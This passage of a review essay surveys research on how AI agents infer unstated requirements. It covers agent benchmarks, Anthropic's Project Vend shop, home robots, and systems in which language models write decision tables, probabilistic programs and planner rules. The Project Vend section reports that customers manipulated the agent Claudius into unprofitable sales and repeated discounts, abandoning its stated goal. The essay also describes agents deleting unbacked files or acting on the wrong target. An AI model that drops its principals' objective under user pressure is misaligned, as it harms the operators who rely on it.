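The car must be at the car wash no matter who is asking. Other unstated requirements depend on the particular user, so a model cannot have learned them in training and has to discover them. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 simulated situations in which an agent could do this by looking around. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space, without saying that it should spare active projects and files that have no backup. An agent passes only if it meets every requirement. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed in 48.3 per cent of the situations. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only situations that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed, so this test too is harder than ordinary use.

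An agent that deletes the only copy of a file may not know that the file has no backup. But it could have checked, and a language model has almost certainly learned that people check for backups before deleting things. In such cases the agent probably lacks a particular fact because it failed to apply a general one. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's main scores don't distinguish failing to apply the general fact from not knowing it.

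*EComAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on shopping tasks that mix stated and unstated requirements. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8 per cent with at most one unstated requirement to 27.2 per cent with three or more. Adding stated requirements did not have this effect, so the agents could apply a requirement once they had it. They could also ask the customer questions, but agents that asked early did no better on the unstated requirements than agents that searched for longer. To ask useful questions, an agent again needs a sense of what might matter.

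The value of information depends on what is at stake, so an agent about to shut down a server should be more careful if a mistake would affect many people. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested this with 69 task families in running software systems, varying how clearly the instruction identified the target and how much damage an error could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs of greater potential damage had only a weak effect. Agents that maximised expected utility would have responded more strongly to those signs.

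Whether an agent asks for clarification can also depend on the software around the model. *AM-Bench* (2026) paired five models with four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and manage its work, and ran them 20,160 times on tasks with various pieces of information missing. How often the agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models. Gaps in the models' knowledge are therefore unlikely to explain much of the variation, since changing the harness doesn't change a model's weights.

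### Running a shop

These tests last minutes, but a cook's or a shopkeeper's judgement has to stay reliable for months. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, message customers and set prices.

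Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but it lost money. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes and that it had an identity crisis. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a shop. One employee questioned the discount for Anthropic staff, pointing out that they were nearly all of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It had accepted the relevant fact but did not keep acting on it.

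This is nearly the opposite of the failure that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse. Their agent would have pursued profit at the expense of everything the instructions left out. Claudius gave up profit, which the instructions mentioned, to please its customers, which they mentioned only indirectly. The written objective was one of several influences on its behaviour, and its general training to be helpful was probably another.

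In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and added better tools, including customer and stock records, and a second agent as chief executive, according to AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of the company's account. The shop expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The company also made Claudius follow procedures, such as researching costs before quoting a price. Such procedures help an agent use knowledge when it needs it, if the agent has that knowledge or can find it but would otherwise not use it. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, the results don't show how much each contributed. Claudius could still be manipulated and still made legal errors, as The Decoder reports.

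### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Claudius relied on people to stock the shelves, so the closest test of learned bodily skill comes from robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction in words and produce movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described one called π0.5. Its training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes, data from other robots, and images and text from the web. The model first produces the next step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then the movements for it.

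The company tested the robots in homes that were not in the training data. The robots put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket without being given a plan of the house or the positions of the objects. Performance improved with the number of homes in the training data, and with about 100 it came close to that of a model trained in the test homes. This is limited but real know-how, because the weights of π0.5 contain what the robot needs to pick up an unfamiliar plate in an unfamiliar kitchen.

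The robots' failures had several causes. They could not manage the unfamiliar handles on some drawers, which suggests they lacked a skill. Sometimes a robot could not see the spill it was supposed to wipe because its own arm was in the way. Robots also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, so they clearly could open a drawer but did not do it at the right moment.

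## Learned systems that write their own decision problems

Many of the language models in these tests had the relevant knowledge but gave it too little weight. One possible remedy is to have a language model describe the problem and an ordinary program do the calculation. The language model then chooses a small world to suit the occasion, a task that Savage left to judgment.

### A decision table for a farmer

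Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, built an early system that works this way. The user states a goal, lists the acts and supplies some relevant text. The system then goes through four steps:

1. The language model names several factors that could affect the goal, such as weather or demand, and a few possible values for each. A state consists of one value for every factor, so eight factors with three values each would give 3⁸ = 6,561 states.
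2. The language model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a program converts the ratings into probabilities. The program treats the factors as independent and draws a sample of states, because there are too many to go through.
3. The program pairs each act with the sampled states. The language model ranks batches of these pairs by how well they serve the user's goal, and a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model turns the rankings into utilities.
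4. The program picks the act with the highest expected utility over the sampled states.

In one test, a farmer had to choose which fruit to plant. The system received a summary of a US government market report from September 2021, and the correct answer was the fruit with the highest price multiplied by yield the following year. There were seven fruits, and each of the 120 possible groups of two or more was a separate problem. Another 120 problems asked which of several stocks to buy for December 2023. At its best, DeLLMa chose correctly in 73.3 per cent of the fruit problems and 64.2 per cent of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 33.3 and 35.0 per cent at a similar cost when asked directly. Liu and colleagues also report accuracy gains of up to 40 per cent over other ways of prompting.

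Models that answered directly tended to echo the tone of the report. For instance, GPT-4 assumed that grapefruit would stay expensive because extreme weather had raised its price the year before. DeLLMa made GPT-4 compare specific states, including some with better weather.

The 120 problems in the fruit test all involve the same seven fruits in the same year, so the test is narrow for its size. Random guessing would get about 30 per cent right. A system that always picked the best-performing fruit when it was available, and guessed otherwise, would get about 69 per cent.

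Liu and colleagues also altered parts of the system to see which mattered. In a version that used less computation, replacing the estimated probabilities with equal ones lowered GPT-4's score only from 60.0 to 58.3 per cent, a difference of two problems. Most of the benefit with GPT-4 therefore seems to come from comparing definite states, although Claude 3 fell further, from 40.8 to 32.5 per cent. Removing one factor at random lowered GPT-4's score to 55.0 per cent. This is a mild test of omission, because a randomly chosen factor often would not change the choice.

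DeLLMa's way of obtaining utilities is also questionable, because expected utility depends on how much better one result is than another, and a ranking gives only their order. Suppose three harvests are worth $0, $9,000 and $10,000, and the language model always ranks them correctly. Nothing in these rankings would make the Bradley–Terry model put the middle harvest closer to either end, so an even chance of $0 or $10,000 looks as good as a certain $9,000. The utilities would be more accurate if the language model sometimes ranked the two good harvests in the wrong order, because the Bradley–Terry model would then place them closer together.

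Treating factors as independent can also mislead. Suppose a fruit's price and yield are each equally likely to be 1 or 3. If they are independent, revenue averages 4. But large harvests tend to lower prices, and if price and yield always move in opposite directions, revenue is always 3. A system that assumes independence would then choose this fruit over a better one with a certain revenue of 3.5.

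### A new program for each question

A probabilistic program, which is a simulation that includes chance, can represent such connections. Each run produces one way that events might have gone. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, suggest that people do something similar when they face an unfamiliar question, building a small model from whatever they know that seems relevant and reasoning within it. The researchers call a system that does this a **model synthesis architecture**. Theirs uses the language model Llama 3.1 70B to write the programs.

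One of their examples is a tug-of-war tournament in which Kay wins the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle. The system works as follows:

1. The language model translates each statement and question into code. The code refers to functions that do not exist yet, such as one for whether an athlete has pulled a muscle.
2. The language model writes eight descriptions of the background in ordinary English, each with a list of which variables depend on which. One description says that such injuries are rare and weaken the athlete in later matches. The language model then scores the descriptions, and the system keeps the best.
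3. The language model turns that description into a program. In Kay's case, the program gives each athlete a 0.05 chance of injury per match and reduces an injured athlete's pulling strength by 30 per cent.
4. The program runs repeatedly, discards the runs that conflict with the reported facts, and uses the rest to answer the questions.

The last step keeps the system from giving too much weight to a surprising result. Suppose the stronger of two teams wins four races in five, and both teams are at first equally likely to be the stronger one. If one team then wins four races and loses one, the odds that it is the stronger are 4⁴ ÷ 4, or 64 to 1. In one of the canoe-racing stories, an athlete usually lost but had one surprising win. People judged this athlete weaker than average, but Llama on its own rated the athlete particularly strong.

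Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments. In the first, 78 participants read about tug-of-war, canoe races and biathlons, with a full explanation of what determined the results. In the second, 80 participants read the same kinds of story with most of the explanation removed. In the third, 20 people added details that would change their own predictions, such as that an athlete had just had an energy drink. Another 20 then judged the stories with these details included. Each story came with eight questions about the athletes and future matches, and participants gave five answers to each question to show how unsure they were.

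The system's answers generally matched people's about as closely as one half of the participants matched the other half. They were closer to people's answers than Llama's were, even when Llama reasoned step by step. This advantage was largest in the third experiment, though there was little difference for the biathlon. Wong and colleagues had written their own program for each sport in the first two experiments, but they had none for the third because those programs had no variable for an energy drink.

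This is good evidence that a language model can add a relevant variable that the programmers had not listed. But the third experiment was less open-ended than it sounds. Wong and colleagues kept only nine of the 81 extra details, all about a single athlete, and excluded general ones such as rain. The system also saw worked examples from other sports. It could rearrange their parts but struggled to invent new ones, and it could not handle an injury that affected later matches until the researchers supplied an example of how to represent the order of events. Because the tournaments were fictional, the experiments measured how closely the system agreed with people, not how accurate it was. Wong and colleagues say the system still needs to be compared with newer reasoning models.

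*Modeling Generalizable Physical Reasoning as Language-Guided Synthesis of Probabilistic Simulation Programs* extends the idea to physics. For each question, a language model writes a simulation using ready-made functions for perceiving, editing and simulating a scene. Across four types of scenario, these simulations matched the programs that earlier researchers had written for each type in how well they explained people's judgements.

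### Writing a planner's rules

In other systems, a language model writes the rules for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of acts leading to a goal. The usual language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL description lists the facts that can hold and each act's preconditions and effects. Anything not listed among an act's effects stays the same, which avoids the narrow frame problem.

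This could correct the models' mistake about the car wash. If the language model lists "the car is at the car wash" as a precondition of washing the car, the planner will never choose to walk there without the car, however short the distance. But if the language model omits that precondition, a planner that minimizes effort will choose to walk every time.

*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a way to look for such errors. A language model writes the rules from a description in ordinary English and receives feedback based on sample problems, plans that solve them, and landmarks, which are facts that must hold at some point in any solution. The sample plans and landmarks can reveal different errors. A plan that involves driving to the car wash would still work if the precondition were missing, so it would not expose the omission.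 The landmark "the car is at the car wash" would expose it, because the faulty rules allow a solution in which the car is never there. But someone has to supply that landmark, and that person must already have noticed the requirement that the language model left out.

Language models also have trouble recognising when PDDL cannot express what someone wants. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that models given instructions for testing video games wrote formal goals even when the instructions could not be expressed or achieved under the game's rules. The prompt had warned them that some instructions might not be fully expressible. A planner that receives such a goal may find no plan, or may find a valid plan for something else.

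### Hanging out the washing

Combining the designs of Liu and colleagues and Wong and colleagues would produce a system that could handle a whole everyday decision. Suppose someone who will be out until six asks it where to hang the washing. The numbers are illustrative:

| Step | Result | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The language model lists acts and variables | Outside, or on a rack indoors; rain or no rain | Problem description |
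| It adds what it knows about drying clothes | Dry by six outside unless it rains; slightly damp indoors | Background facts |
| It estimates probabilities from a weather forecast | Rain: 0.3 | Background facts |
| It compares the possible results | Dry 10, slightly damp 6, soaked 0 | A guess at the user's preferences |
| A program calculates expected utility | Outside 7, indoors 6 | Computation |

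The system recommends hanging the washing outside. The user still has to know how to peg out a sheet.

Suppose builders next door are about to cut stone, which will cover the garden in dust. The user saw them arrive but did not think to mention it. If dusty washing rates a 2, hanging it outside is worth only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and the rack is much better. The program calculated correctly, but for a problem that left out the builders.

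Adding dust as a variable would not have helped much. If the language model gave it a probability of 0.02, the value of hanging the washing outside would fall only from 7 to about 6.89. Asking the user about dust would reveal the problem, but the question has an expected value of only 0.02 × (6 − 1.4), or about 0.09. The system could ask about many other unlikely things, and a user would soon tire of answering.

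Showing the user the list of variables may work better. Liu and colleagues emphasise that people can inspect each step of DeLLMa's reasoning. A user who sees that the system considered only rain may remember the builders, but is less likely to do so if a chatbot just recommends the garden. However, people usually spot errors in a list more easily than omissions.

### When the description is wrong

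These systems do much of what Savage left to judgment. Blume and colleagues gave their agent a fixed list of tests, but a language model can write a new list for each question. Wong and colleagues' system chooses a small model without the full one that Icard and Goodman's formula requires. Researchers can run, change and test this process, but they cannot read off why it treated one variable as relevant and not another, because that depends on the language model's weights. Language models are also sensitive to wording, so two versions of the same question may lead to programs that are each consistent but conflict with each other.

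Wong and colleagues' system checks only that the finished program runs and returns answers. It could also check how many runs are discarded, because if hardly any simulated tournaments match the reported results, the program may have left something out. But matches are also rare when the reported events are unusual. With a 0.05 chance of injury, Kay's pulled muscle alone eliminates 19 runs in 20. This check also wouldn't help with the washing, because nothing the user said conflicts with a program that has no builders in it.

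An agent that can act repeatedly has more chance of discovering its mistakes. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes one that learns video games by considering many theories of the rules, each written as a program it can run. It updates the probability of each theory T using its own experience E and other players' advice L:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(T) · P(E | T) · P(L | T)

Suppose the agent is 90 per cent confident that red blocks are safe. It then receives a warning to avoid them. If that warning is nine times as likely when the blocks are deadly as when they are safe, the agent's confidence falls to 50 per cent. If the agent then touches a red block and the game ends immediately, it has strong evidence that red blocks are deadly.

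However, the agent writes all its theories in a single game-description language, so it cannot consider a rule that the language cannot express. The later *OPINE-World* (2026) is aimed at a related problem. Its subtitle indicates that it prioritizes "ontology error" when exploring new games, which presumably means mistakes about what kinds of things a game contains. The survey *World Models* (2026) treats as open whether knowledge from text is enough for reliable planning, or whether a system must also learn explicitly how its environment changes.

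Learning from failure works well in a game because the agent can lose and start again. But the person with the washing doesn't find out about the dust until six o'clock, and by then a better program can help only with the next load.
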